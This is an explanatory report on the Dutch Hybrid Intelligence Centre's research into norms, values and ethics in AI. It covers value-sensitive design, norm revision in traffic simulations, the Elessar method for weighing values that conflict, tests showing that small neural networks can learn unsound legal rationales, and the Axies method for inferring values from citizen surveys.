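# Norms, ethics and values in the responsible AI research of the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre

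## The centre, its questions about responsibility, and the Delft design tradition

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. It started at the end of 2019 and runs for ten years. Most of its members are computer scientists, but it also includes psychologists, specialists in AI and law, and ethicists of technology. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence (HI) as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's abilities and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. In Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence*, Catholijn Jonker, a professor of interactive intelligence at TU Delft and one of the programme's applicants, illustrated the idea with a sheepdog,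 which strengthens the shepherd's own ability to herd sheep.

The comparison with a sheepdog is limited, because AI systems also help with medical diagnoses and apply benefit law. The centre made responsibility one of its four founding research lines, next to collaboration, adaptation and explanation. Researchers in this line, called Responsible HI, study how hybrid systems can respect the law, social norms and moral values. Frank van Harmelen, the computer scientist at VU Amsterdam who leads the programme, gave a practical reason for it in Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*: meaningful collaboration depends on shared values and goals, so a machine that joins a team has to take them into account.

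### Funding, members and research lines

The centre is funded by a Gravitation grant. Through this scheme, which the education ministry pays for, the Dutch Research Council (NWO) supports groups of leading researchers for ten years of fundamental work. According to Delft Design for Values' *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes* (2019), the centre received €19.0 million out of some €113 million for six programmes. TU Delft puts the grant at €20 million, which appears to be rounded up, since the University of Groningen's *Gravitation grant for designing hybrid intelligence* gives the amount as "nearly EUR 20 million".

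Six universities founded the centre: VU Amsterdam, which coordinates it, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The University of Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021 (University of Twente, *Hybrid Intelligence*), which probably explains why TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) counts seven universities. Van Harmelen's early plan was for more than 50 doctoral students and postdocs over the ten years, but the programme has outgrown it. His later slides, in *Hybrid Intelligence*, count 30 in a first cohort, 20 in a second and 25 more for 2025 to 2028. In 2024 the centre received approval for its second five years. Rineke Verbrugge, a Groningen logician and co-founder, told Vlek (2024), in *A human should decide when it comes to matters of life or death*, that the researchers hope to bring their applications close enough to completion for someone else to market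 them.

Bart Verheij, a Groningen professor of AI and argumentation, co-coordinated the Responsible line from 2019 to 2023, according to the University of Groningen's profile of Verheij. Whether the four lines still organise the work is less clear. In Cultural AI's *Hybrid Intelligence*, a partner's description of the centre, they are the "original organisation", which hints at a later regrouping. Yet VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* still presents all four as current. It seems safest to take the lines as the way the centre first divided up its questions, and not as a chart of who works where today. The questions themselves have certainly survived. Utrecht University's *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) offered a four-year project, with supervisors in Utrecht and Delft, on how an agent can learn the norms of its team and justify what it does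 by them. (An agent, in this field, is a software system or robot that chooses actions on behalf of people or together with them.)

### Ethical reasoning about systems and by systems

The 2020 agenda is the best guide to the Responsible line's original aims. In it, Akata and colleagues divide the subject into two parts.

Ethical reasoning *about* HI systems is work for people, above all lawyers, philosophers and designers. Much of it concerns liability, or who pays if a partly autonomous system causes harm. Lawyers and computer scientists misunderstand each other on this subject because they use the same words differently. For example, a legal person need not be a moral agent, and a machine can be autonomous in the engineer's sense without being self-conscious. Human autonomy also does not rule out strict liability, which makes a party pay for damage regardless of fault. The remedies under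 discussion include strict liability for manufacturers, a reversed burden of proof and compulsory certification.

Ethical reasoning *by* HI systems means that the system itself weighs what it ought to do. Akata and colleagues call this the more controversial half, because it is unresolved whether machines can understand ethics at all and whose ethics they should have. Some researchers program a well-known moral theory directly into the system. Others let users tell the system their own norms and values while it is running, so that a decision results from the exchange. The argument for this interactive approach is that the right way to support someone depends heavily on the situation, particularly with personal and intimate technology.

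Work on AI and law is further along than work on AI and ethics. Rule-based programs have long helped to process social benefits and taxes on a large scale, but experts have to put the legal knowledge into them, which is slow and expensive. Learning from large collections of legal text might remove that bottleneck, though Akata and colleagues expected it to be hard. They also complained that most work in both fields neglects the collective side of behaviour. To address this, they pointed to research on normative multi-agent systems, in which explicit norms govern a whole group of agents.

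### The six research questions

The agenda's part on responsibility closes with six questions. In plainer words than the original, they are:

1. How can developers bring ethical, legal and societal considerations into the making of a hybrid system?
2. What is the best way to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour, so as to prove its ethical "scope"?
3. How should researchers measure ethical, legal and societal performance, and compare systems that people designed with systems that learned?
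4. What concerns does it raise to develop systems that can reason about the ethical, legal and societal consequences of their own actions?
5. Which methodology can keep such systems aligned with these considerations through design, development and use?
6. What new computational techniques do mixed groups of humans and agents require?

Akata and colleagues label questions 1 to 3 "ethics in design" and questions 4 and 5 "ethics by design", and give question 6 no label. One of the agenda's scenarios can illustrate the difference. A robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukaemia through long stays in hospital. It answers simple questions about diet itself and passes difficult medical ones to the staff. If the designers set that rule in advance, after asking what a robot should be allowed to tell a sick child, that is ethics in design. The dog also monitors the patient's mood and advises the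 specialists about it. If it could work out for itself whether to pass on something the teenager had said in confidence, that would be ethics by design.

The other questions depend on question 3, because without a measure nobody can tell whether their answers are good. An early result from the centre shows how a measure can mislead. Verheij and the doctoral student Cor Steging formalised a rule of Dutch law that defines a tort, a wrong for which someone may owe compensation. They generated data from the rule and trained a machine-learning model on the data. Since they knew the rule, they could check whether the model had learned it. Most of the model's answers were right, but it had not learned the rule, as Verheij explained in the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023). A high score on cases is therefore weak evidence that a system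 follows the law behind them. Verheij concluded that humans have to stay in the loop for now.

### Values, norms and how they conflict

A value is an abstract ideal, such as freedom or safety, that motivates people and that they use to justify their actions. A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, such as a law, a house rule or a promise. Verbrugge's doctoral students study written and unwritten norms. One of the examples Vlek mentions, the question of when it is acceptable to share a photograph of a friend on Facebook, illustrates both terms.

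Privacy is a value here, and "ask before you post" is a norm that serves it. Someone can follow the norm without protecting a friend's privacy, for example when the friend agrees only because the whole table is listening.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose the picture comes from a birthday party, and the host has promised to post photographs that evening for a grandmother who could not travel. The friend has gone home and does not answer the phone. The host cannot both keep the promise, which serves family closeness, and wait for the friend's permission, which serves privacy.

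According to Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at TU Delft, something has value in a given context if one of its properties there gives people a *pro tanto* reason to respond to it positively. The definition appears in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. A *pro tanto* reason counts, though other reasons may outweigh it. A car's safety gives people such a reason, but its red colour probably doesn't. On this definition, privacy remains a value even when other reasons outweigh it.

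A person in the host's position gets by without a set procedure, but software that manages photographs needs one. Researchers in the Netherlands were working on such procedures before the centre existed. In 2018, Birna van Riemsdijk, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda and is now at Twente, published a method with Alex Kayal and others for automatically resolving conflicts between norms based on the user's values. Her University of Twente profile also lists a study from the same year that tried out support for children's values in a location-sharing app.

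### Value-sensitive design and its Delft form

The idea that engineers should deal with values before a product exists goes back to value-sensitive design, a family of methods that Batya Friedman and colleagues pioneered in the United States in the 1990s. Designers who use these methods consider both direct stakeholders, who operate a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. The friend in the photograph, who may never have opened the app, is an indirect stakeholder. According to *About VSD*, the Value Sensitive Design Lab's introduction, designers should also distinguish their own values from those the technology explicitly supports and from those of the stakeholders. For example, a company may care about growth and advertise connection, while the friend wants to be left alone.

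In Delft the approach is usually called "design for values", and its best-known advocates there are the philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Van de Poel. Van de Poel's contribution matters most for the centre because it deals with turning values into design requirements, a step at which good intentions are often lost. Engineers need requirements that someone can check, and they cannot build directly to a value such as privacy or sustainability. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes the value hierarchy that Van de Poel proposed in a 2013 paper, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers must first conceptualise the value, which means saying what it means in general, and then specify it for the context at hand.

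His main example is housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare. To specify that value, designers ask what a decent response to it would be in a henhouse. They arrive at the norms that a hen should have enough room, a place to lay her eggs, something to scratch in and somewhere to perch. These norms are still too vague to build from, since they don't define "enough room". The European Union's 1999 directive on laying hens has the kind of figures a builder can follow and an inspector can check. In what it calls enriched cages, each hen must have at least 750 square centimetres of cage area and 15 centimetres of perch, as well as a nest and litter.

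The hierarchy also works from the bottom up. The 15 centimetres of perch are required for the sake of letting every hen roost, which is in turn for the sake of her welfare. *For the sake of* is the second relation that connects the levels, alongside specification. Critics can use it to question a requirement, which may not belong in the hierarchy if nobody can say which norm it serves.

But each step down the hierarchy takes judgement and knowledge of the particular setting. The number 750 does not follow from the concept of welfare, and someone who thinks that welfare requires a life outdoors would reject the cage, however large. Conflicts between values make these steps harder, because more room per hen generally means more expensive eggs. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues, in *A robot with human values*, applied value-sensitive design to an agricultural robot. They found that it widened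 the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements, but one of the five limitations they list is that it was unclear about what to do when values conflict. Akata and colleagues had already said that design for values needs more research on translating abstract values into concrete requirements before it can deliver responsible HI.

### Finding out which values are at stake

The hierarchy starts from a value that somebody has to supply, which is already difficult. In *Self-Reflection on Personal Values to support Value-Sensitive Design*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, including Jonker, objected that value-sensitive design has no clear steps for drawing values out of the people concerned. The same group developed the point in a longer article, *Elicitation of situated values* (2011), which deals with values relevant to a specific real-life context. Asked in a meeting room,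 most people will say that they value privacy. When an app asks for their location on the way home, they may care about something else, which they may not have put into words before. Pommeranz and colleagues argued that existing techniques gave people neither the context nor the means to reflect on this.

Pommeranz and colleagues proposed a tool in two parts. A mobile application would let people reflect on their values during everyday life, borrowing from experience sampling, a research method that prompts participants for short reports during the day. A website would then let them think about the deeper values behind those moments and discuss them with the designers. They presented a design and ideas for building it. They argue well that the gap exists, but their evidence that an app would close it is much weaker.

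Jonker has kept returning to the problem since, often with Pradeep Murukannaiah, a computer scientist at TU Delft. Both helped develop Axies, a 2022 method in which people and language software together identify the values that matter in a specific context. Murukannaiah also co-edited the 2023 workshop proceedings of the centre's conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence. *Design of Responsible Hybrid Intelligence (Preface)* (van Leeuwen, Steging and Verheij, 2023) introduces a workshop in that volume on this line of research.

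Jonker is also the main institutional link between the centre and the Delft tradition. According to her *Research Projects & Programmes*, she is a co-principal investigator of the centre and sits on its executive board. In 2017 she and Van den Hoven founded the Delft Design for Values institute, which brings together researchers from all the university's faculties. The two also run TU Delft's Digital Ethics Centre, he as scientific director and she as co-director, according to TU Delft's *Our Team*. The Digital Ethics Centre's stated aim, to turn ethical values into design requirements that engineers and regulators can use, closely matches Van de Poel's hierarchy. Van de Poel belongs to a different Gravitation programme, on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. Jonker is also a co-applicant in that programme and helped set up its ties with the Hybrid Intelligence Centre.

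The overlap between projects makes it easy to credit the centre with too much. Jonker lists fourteen current projects, three of them Gravitation programmes. The same page includes a Delft programme on meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough influence over a system to answer for it. Any of several sources may have funded a paper on values by Jonker or Murukannaiah, so it counts as the centre's own work only if the authors' affiliations or the funding note connect it to the centre.

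## Formal models and simulations: agents that reason about norms, ethics and law

The 2020 agenda recommended normative multi-agent systems for studying collective behaviour. They are also useful in practice. The operator of a shared system, such as a motorway full of self-driving cars, usually did not build the agents that use it and cannot see how they make decisions, but can set norms and attach consequences to breaking them.

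### Writing, enforcing and revising a norm

Deontic logic, the logic of duty, sorts norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, as Alcaraz explains in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a Luxembourg thesis on norm-following agents. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) work with prohibitions that consist of a condition that activates the prohibition, a state that it forbids, and a deadline that ends it. In their example, a journey violates the norm if the car exceeds 70 km/h after reaching kilometre 2 of a motorway and before reaching kilometre 7.

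This formula does not include the sanction. When a vehicle enters, a monitoring component sends it the norm and the penalty, then logs its journey kilometre by kilometre. (At the 2023 workshop that van Leeuwen and colleagues organised, Annet Onnes, Silja Renooij and Mehdi Dastani presented a paper on the normative monitoring of black-box systems.) Instead of punishing violations, the operator could make them impossible, which researchers call regimentation. Dell'Anna and colleagues prefer sanctions because they leave the agents more autonomy. In their simulation, three quarters of the vehicles always obey the norm. The rest ignore it and drive as fast as they can, as if they could afford the fine.

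Drivers can also obey a norm that fails to achieve its purpose. Suppose the operator wants low emissions and short journeys but can set norms only in terms of position, speed, vehicle type and distance to the vehicle ahead. The operator then has to guess which limit will serve those aims. Dell'Anna and colleagues use an algorithm to find one instead. A person or program first labels each recorded journey as good or bad. In the experiments, a good journey over the ten kilometres took less than 450 seconds and kept peak CO2 emissions below 100 grams per second. The algorithm receives only the labels, not these criteria, and looks for a norm that forbids the bad journeys and allows the good ones.

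If the current norm forbids good journeys, the algorithm can weaken it, for example by applying it only to trucks or by letting it expire sooner. If the norm allows bad journeys, the algorithm can strengthen it, for example by lowering the speed limit. A single change can do both. Checking whether a perfect norm exists is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The algorithm therefore generates a limited number of candidates from the recorded data and keeps the one that classifies the most journeys correctly.

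Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles, each with a randomly chosen speed norm. On average, the original norms classified 54% of journeys correctly. Weakening the norms raised this only to 56%, since most were already too lax. Strengthening them raised it to 75%, and altering them raised it to 78%. Picking at random from the altered candidates gave 51%, so the improvement depends on the selection step.

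These averages describe the same journeys that the algorithm used to revise the norm. Drivers change their behaviour when a limit changes, and very strict limits produced traffic jams in the simulation, so the revised norm may work less well on future traffic. The method also takes the operator's objectives as given. If these cover only emissions and travel time, the revision will not account for night-time noise in a village beside the motorway.

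### Choosing when people's values conflict

An agent that must consider the villagers as well as the drivers needs a representation of what each of them values. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) give one to a personal assistant on a phone. The paper is background to the centre's work rather than a product of it. Pradeep Murukannaiah of TU Delft is a co-author, but the other three worked at North Carolina State University, and the US Department of Defense funded the research.

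The test case is an app that shares its user's location. In one scenario, a student named Frank has promised to tell his mother where he is when he is away from home. He meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, and Harold forbids him to share Harold's location publicly. Because they are together, sharing Frank's location publicly would also reveal Harold's.

For each possible action, the agent estimates how far the action promotes each value of each person affected. Norms enter the calculation here, because the estimates take account of whether an action complies with the norms and what sanctions it would bring. No norm is absolute. Each value also has a weight for each person. The agent then applies an adapted version of VIKOR, an existing method for decisions with several criteria, which works as follows:

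- Loss on one value = weight × (best score of any action − this action's score) / (best score − worst score). If all actions score the same on a value, the loss is zero.
- S = the sum of an action's losses.
- R = the largest of those losses.
- Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the total loss (S) relative to the largest single loss (R) in the combined score Q. The agent chooses the action with the lowest Q if the next-lowest Q is higher by at least a set threshold, or if that action also ranks first on S and R. Otherwise the agent may take any action whose Q is within the threshold of the lowest. R is included because of the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours the arrangement in which the worst-off do best.

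The example is the birthday photograph, except that the host would also enjoy some attention online. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Action | Host: family closeness (weight 3) | Host: recognition (weight 2) | Friend: privacy (weight 4) | S | R | Q (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post openly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Send to the grandmother only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
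| Post nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |

Posting openly has the smallest total loss, but all of it falls on the friend. Sending the picture only to the grandmother has the lowest Q, so the software does that. If k were above two thirds, posting openly would have the lowest Q instead. Choosing k therefore means deciding how much one person may lose for the sake of the total, which is an ethical question. Ajmeri and colleagues set k to 0.5 in their own example.

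The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the host claimed a weight of 5 for recognition instead of 2, posting openly would win for any value of k. A fixed rating scale limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, and Ajmeri and colleagues accept that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. R also measures the largest loss on one value, not the largest loss to one person, so someone who loses moderately on four values may get less protection than someone who loses heavily on one.

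To test the rule, Ajmeri and colleagues asked 58 students, 81% of them men, whom they would share their location with in eight situations, from attending a graduation ceremony to using a fake ID at a bar. They then simulated 580 agents with these students' preferences and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. Fairness in the table is the inverse of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period, so higher is better in every column.

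| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the phone's owner only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Take the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

As expected, a rule that penalises large losses improves the worst case. The average result is more informative. Elessar beat majority choice by about 2% in this mixed society and fell behind it only where most users were relaxed about privacy, by 1.383 to 1.387. The most restrictive option did poorly. Caution about privacy also has drawbacks, for instance when someone is stuck in a hurricane and their family wants to know where they are.

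All these figures depend on utilities that the researchers preset from the survey answers and used both to choose actions and to score them. The simulation can therefore show what the rule does if the utilities are right, but not whether they are right, because no student was affected by the app's decisions. The choice of Rawls is also open to question. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, point out that a single ethical principle can give unintuitive results. They combine several, although these may then conflict.

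### When norms and values drift apart

Elessar treats both norms and people's values as fixed while it decides, but both change over the years. In *New Foundations*, a vision paper co-written with Jonker, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) had already called for research on whole sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and software agents act together under common norms. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) ask how to keep such a system's norms in line with its members' values. Two of the seven authors, Murukannaiah and Davide Dell'Anna, thank the centre for funding. The paper, which appeared in a conference track for "blue sky ideas", offers a conceptual model and six research challenges but no experiments.

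In the model, each member of the system is a pair, made up of a person or organisation and the software agent that acts for them. The person stays accountable for what the pair does, and more so the more autonomous the agent is. An organisation sets the norms. The system is in equilibrium when norms and values align, so that members can follow the norms without acting against their values. Ajmeri and colleagues do not ask for a perfect fit. Near-equilibrium may be enough, and they think some disobedience can be healthy. Their examples of misalignment come mostly from the pandemic:

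| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated against their religious principles |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone does not wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
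| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Misalignment can build up slowly and then have sudden effects, and the paper describes two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change of norms, for example when people lose confidence that an organisation can keep them safe and stop following its rules. At the second, a norm permanently changes people's values, because they adopt it so readily that they come to care about what it protects. Nobody yet knows where these thresholds lie, and Ajmeri and colleagues suggest looking for them with game theory and simulations.

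That would require a number for how well a norm fits a value. Barez and Torr (2023), working outside the centre, propose one in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They average how far each step moves towards or away from the value, across every course of events possible under the norm. For a self-driving car, "always drive slow" scores 0 on safety, and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The calculation treats all courses of events as equally likely, so a trip that ends in a crash counts as much as an uneventful one. Barez and Torr acknowledge that they have not validated the measure empirically.

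The 2026 paper pairs two remedies for misalignment. In norm revision, the organisation changes the rules. Dell'Anna's motorway algorithm is an example, although it responds to the operator's objectives rather than the members' values. In value reflection, the members reconsider what matters to them. They may change the order or strength of their preferences, or become aware of a value they had not put into words. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a system needs both. If only the norms change, the organisation has to keep adjusting them to its members' passing preferences, and it can respond to persistent conflicts only with stricter and more complicated rules.

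This is reasonable, and people do sometimes change their minds for good reasons, but the paper does not settle who decides whether the norm or the person's preferences should take priority. It describes reflection as internal to each member, which is a person paired with a software module. The module would watch for conflicts, start the reflection and consult the person "when necessary". If the module also judges when that is, it could revise the preferences it acts on without asking the person.

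The organisation also has an interest in the outcome, since persuading people may be easier than changing a rule. If the lung patient, for example, learns to care less about her own protection, the measured misalignment goes down even though her lungs are no safer.

The agenda contains some safeguards. Its measures should account for minority values and distinguish willing compliance from compliance out of fear of sanctions, and people should be able to audit the reflection. It also asks for fair and transparent deliberation, but only about changes to norms. These safeguards would miss the patient's case, because she is no longer afraid and has given up. A stronger safeguard would let the software point out a conflict but leave every change of preference to the person. The organisation could also be required to reconsider its norm first whenever the burden falls on a minority.

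### Right answers for unsound reasons

An agent may also learn its norms from examples instead of reasoning from explicit rules. Alcaraz describes a trade-off in which explicit norms are transparent but hard to apply in large, uncertain environments, while learning works in such environments but gives no guarantee about what the system has learned. A Utrecht and Groningen project in the centre's Responsible line addresses this problem. According to Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, a system can perform well on an "unsound rationale", meaning that it follows a pattern other than the real rule but still gets most answers right.

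The tort-law experiment by Verheij and Steging, with its artificial cases from a known rule, was a way to detect this. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, report it together with a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, which Trevor Bench-Capon had devised for a study in 1993. An applicant must meet six conditions:

- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men;
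- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Neural networks trained on 2,400 cases gave the right answer about 99% of the time. The researchers then tested them on cases in which only one condition was in doubt. The networks scored 50 to 53% when that condition was age and gender, and 50%, no better than chance, when it was distance. These failures did not show up in the ordinary test because its rejected applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a network could miss two of the rules and still reject almost all of these applicants. Bench-Capon had calculated that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of such cases.

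Training on 50,000 cases of the same kind raised the scores only slightly, to 60–65% for age and gender and 64–67% for distance. The researchers then trained networks on 50,000 cases in which every rejected applicant failed exactly one condition. The simplest network now scored 98.5% for age and gender and 97% for distance. This showed that the networks could learn the rules, but that the first training set had done little to make them do so.

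The tort-law data come from a real rule, articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code. Ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone must pay for damage, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them were perfect or nearly perfect. With 500 training cases, they still got 98 to 99% right on the ordinary test, but they had largely missed imputability, the requirement that the act was the person's fault or that the law or common opinion holds them accountable for it. On cases where only imputability was in doubt, they scored 91 to 94%, compared with 87.5% for a network that always answered "must pay".

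Steging and colleagues report that the networks gave the wrong answer in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable, which does not quite fit their other figures. The act is not imputable in 16 of the 128 test cases, and errors in 87.5% of those would bring the overall score down to 89%. The reported score of 91 to 94% implies that the networks got roughly half to three quarters of the 16 wrong. Either way, they would often have made people pay for damage for which they are not legally liable.

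This may be because such cases are rare. Of the 912 possible cases in which nobody has to pay, only those 16 depend on imputability alone. A training set with 250 "no" cases would contain four or five of them, which is very little to learn a legal requirement from.

Steging and colleagues turn their approach into a general method, similar to how programmers test parts of their software separately. They first check that the system's overall accuracy is good enough. Someone who knows the field then writes test cases for each condition to find which ones the system has missed. The researchers can use the results to improve the training data, as they did for the welfare benefit. In its project description, Utrecht University also envisages protocols with which users themselves guide a system towards correct knowledge.

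The method works well because the researchers wrote the rule down beforehand, but with real judgments nobody has a complete rule to check against. Artificial cases also leave out much of what makes law difficult. For example, a court has to decide whether someone breached an unwritten duty of care, but the network receives that answer as one of its ten inputs. The networks were also tiny, with at most 24 units in any layer between input and output, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's language models.

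Later work from the group addresses some of these limits. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues, now including Bench-Capon, shared the artificial datasets with other researchers. Steging's publications at the University of Groningen also include a paper on improving rationales with small, inconsistent and incomplete data. Such data is closer to what a court's archive would provide. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) extends the use of generated reasoning tasks to language models.

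## Finding out what people value: annotation studies and citizen surveys

Elessar can weigh a friend's privacy against a host's wish for recognition only after someone has supplied a list of values and a weight for each. Enrico Liscio, who wrote a dissertation at TU Delft under Jonker and Murukannaiah, studied how to obtain both from what people do and write. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, call this value inference and divide it into three steps:

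- Identification establishes which values matter for a particular decision.
- Estimation works out how each person ranks those values.
- Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group.

The researchers do not think software alone can identify what people value. People are often unaware of their own value preferences, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to those preferences.

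Most of the evidence comes from two Dutch surveys from spring 2020. Both used Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), in which citizens choose among policy options within limits and can explain their choices in writing. One survey asked which Covid-19 restrictions the government should lift, and yielded 59,461 usable written opinions. The other asked 1,376 people about the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a northern municipality, and yielded 3,221 opinions.

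### Identifying values with Axies

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for finding context-specific values, which apply to one situation and are defined to fit it. Researchers could instead start from an existing list, but its values may be too general for a particular decision. The best-known list, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten values, among them security, tradition and self-direction. A council planning wind turbines probably learns more from asking residents to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction.

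A small group of annotators reads opinions from a survey and notes the values behind them. Nobody can read 59,461 opinions, so software decides what each annotator sees next. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns every opinion into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A value gets a vector too, which the software computes from its name and keywords. For each unread opinion *o*, the software then keeps track of one number:

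d(o) = the smallest distance between *o* and any opinion already shown to the group, or any value already on this annotator's list

The annotator next sees the opinion with the largest d(o). Suppose she has just read that loneliness kills more people than the virus, and has noted "mental health" as a value. Remarks about lonely grandparents then move down the queue, and a remark about bankrupt cafés moves up. She stops when new opinions no longer change her list. This rule quickly finds varied opinions but does not account for how common each one is, so a value on the list may matter to thousands of people or to very few.

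The annotators then merge their lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the group decides whether to combine them, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, the group writes a goal for each value. The goal for mental health, for example, is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being. Reading and merging took each annotator about three hours per topic.

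Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, a study partly funded by the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, compared lists of values for specific topics with Schwartz's list. Six annotators in two groups of three produced a list each for Covid-19 and for energy. Two policy experts rated how useful it would be for a policy-maker to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list it came from. Another 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label 100 opinions per topic.

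| Measure | Covid-19 values compared with Schwartz's | Energy values compared with Schwartz's |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for policy on that topic | Higher, large effect | Higher, large effect |
| Clarity to laypeople | No significant difference | Lower, large effect |
| Ease of telling two values apart | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Number of values found per opinion | Higher | Higher |
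| Agreement between people labelling the same opinion | Higher | Higher |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for Axies, because they record what people did with the lists and not just what they thought of them. Agreement was still low for every list. The expert ratings are weaker evidence, since both experts were graduate students with a background in technology and policy who had already done a similar task for the 2021 paper. The six annotators were also researchers who worked on values, so it is uncertain how well council officials would do.

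Liscio and colleagues also conclude that different groups arrive at consistent lists. Some of the matches are convincing, such as "planning for rainy days" in one energy list and "technical reliability" in the other, which both concern unforeseen trouble. But their criterion was lenient, because each value had to share only one labelled opinion out of 100 with some value in the other list.

None of this shows whether the software helps. *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, a short 2022 paper by Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah, left a comparison with a fully manual method to future work. Three people working by hand from a random sample of opinions might produce an equally good list. The missing comparison is a serious gap because the method's main claimed advantage is that it combines human and machine.

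### Estimating a person's ranking from choices and reasons

Someone may install solar panels for the climate, for the electricity bill or for both, so the choice alone does not reveal the value behind it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried to identify the values behind people's choices in the energy survey. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and could give a reason for each allocation. The analysis covers the 876 participants who gave at least one reason and excludes the 500 who gave none.

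Four annotators had already labelled the reasons with 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The values did not come from Axies, so the study does not test identification and estimation in sequence.

The method starts from a table that links a value to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mention the value. A person's score for a value is the sum of the points they gave to the policies linked to it. If their written reason for a policy mentions a value that ranks below others they did not mention, the method assumes that the table is wrong about this person, removes the links between the policy and those higher-ranked values, and recalculates the scores.

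A hypothetical resident might give 60 points to letting inhabitants generate their own energy and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. In the study's table, all five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost-effectiveness and nature to the second. She explains only her first choice, writing that villages should decide for themselves, and this comment counts as an expression of self-determination.

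| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after her reason counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

A final step breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned, so self-determination moves from joint last to first. As a side effect, leadership and cooperation now outrank nature, although she mentioned none of the three. They kept their points only because they did not initially rank above self-determination.

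Liscio and colleagues prioritize reasons because they follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding. Someone who values privacy, for example, will consider how a proposal affects their privacy. If a value influenced a choice, it should therefore appear in the person's explanation of that choice.

To test the method, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. Both evaluators judged 269 of the comparisons and agreed on only 122 of them, or 45%. On those 122, the full method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone.

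That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the choices-only version was a weak baseline. It puts cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every participant, since the starting table links that value to all six policies. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, so they were likely to agree with a method that relies on them. A version that ignored the choices and counted how often each value appeared in the reasons did almost as well as the full method. The study therefore supports asking people why they chose something, but gives little support to its particular way of combining choices and reasons.

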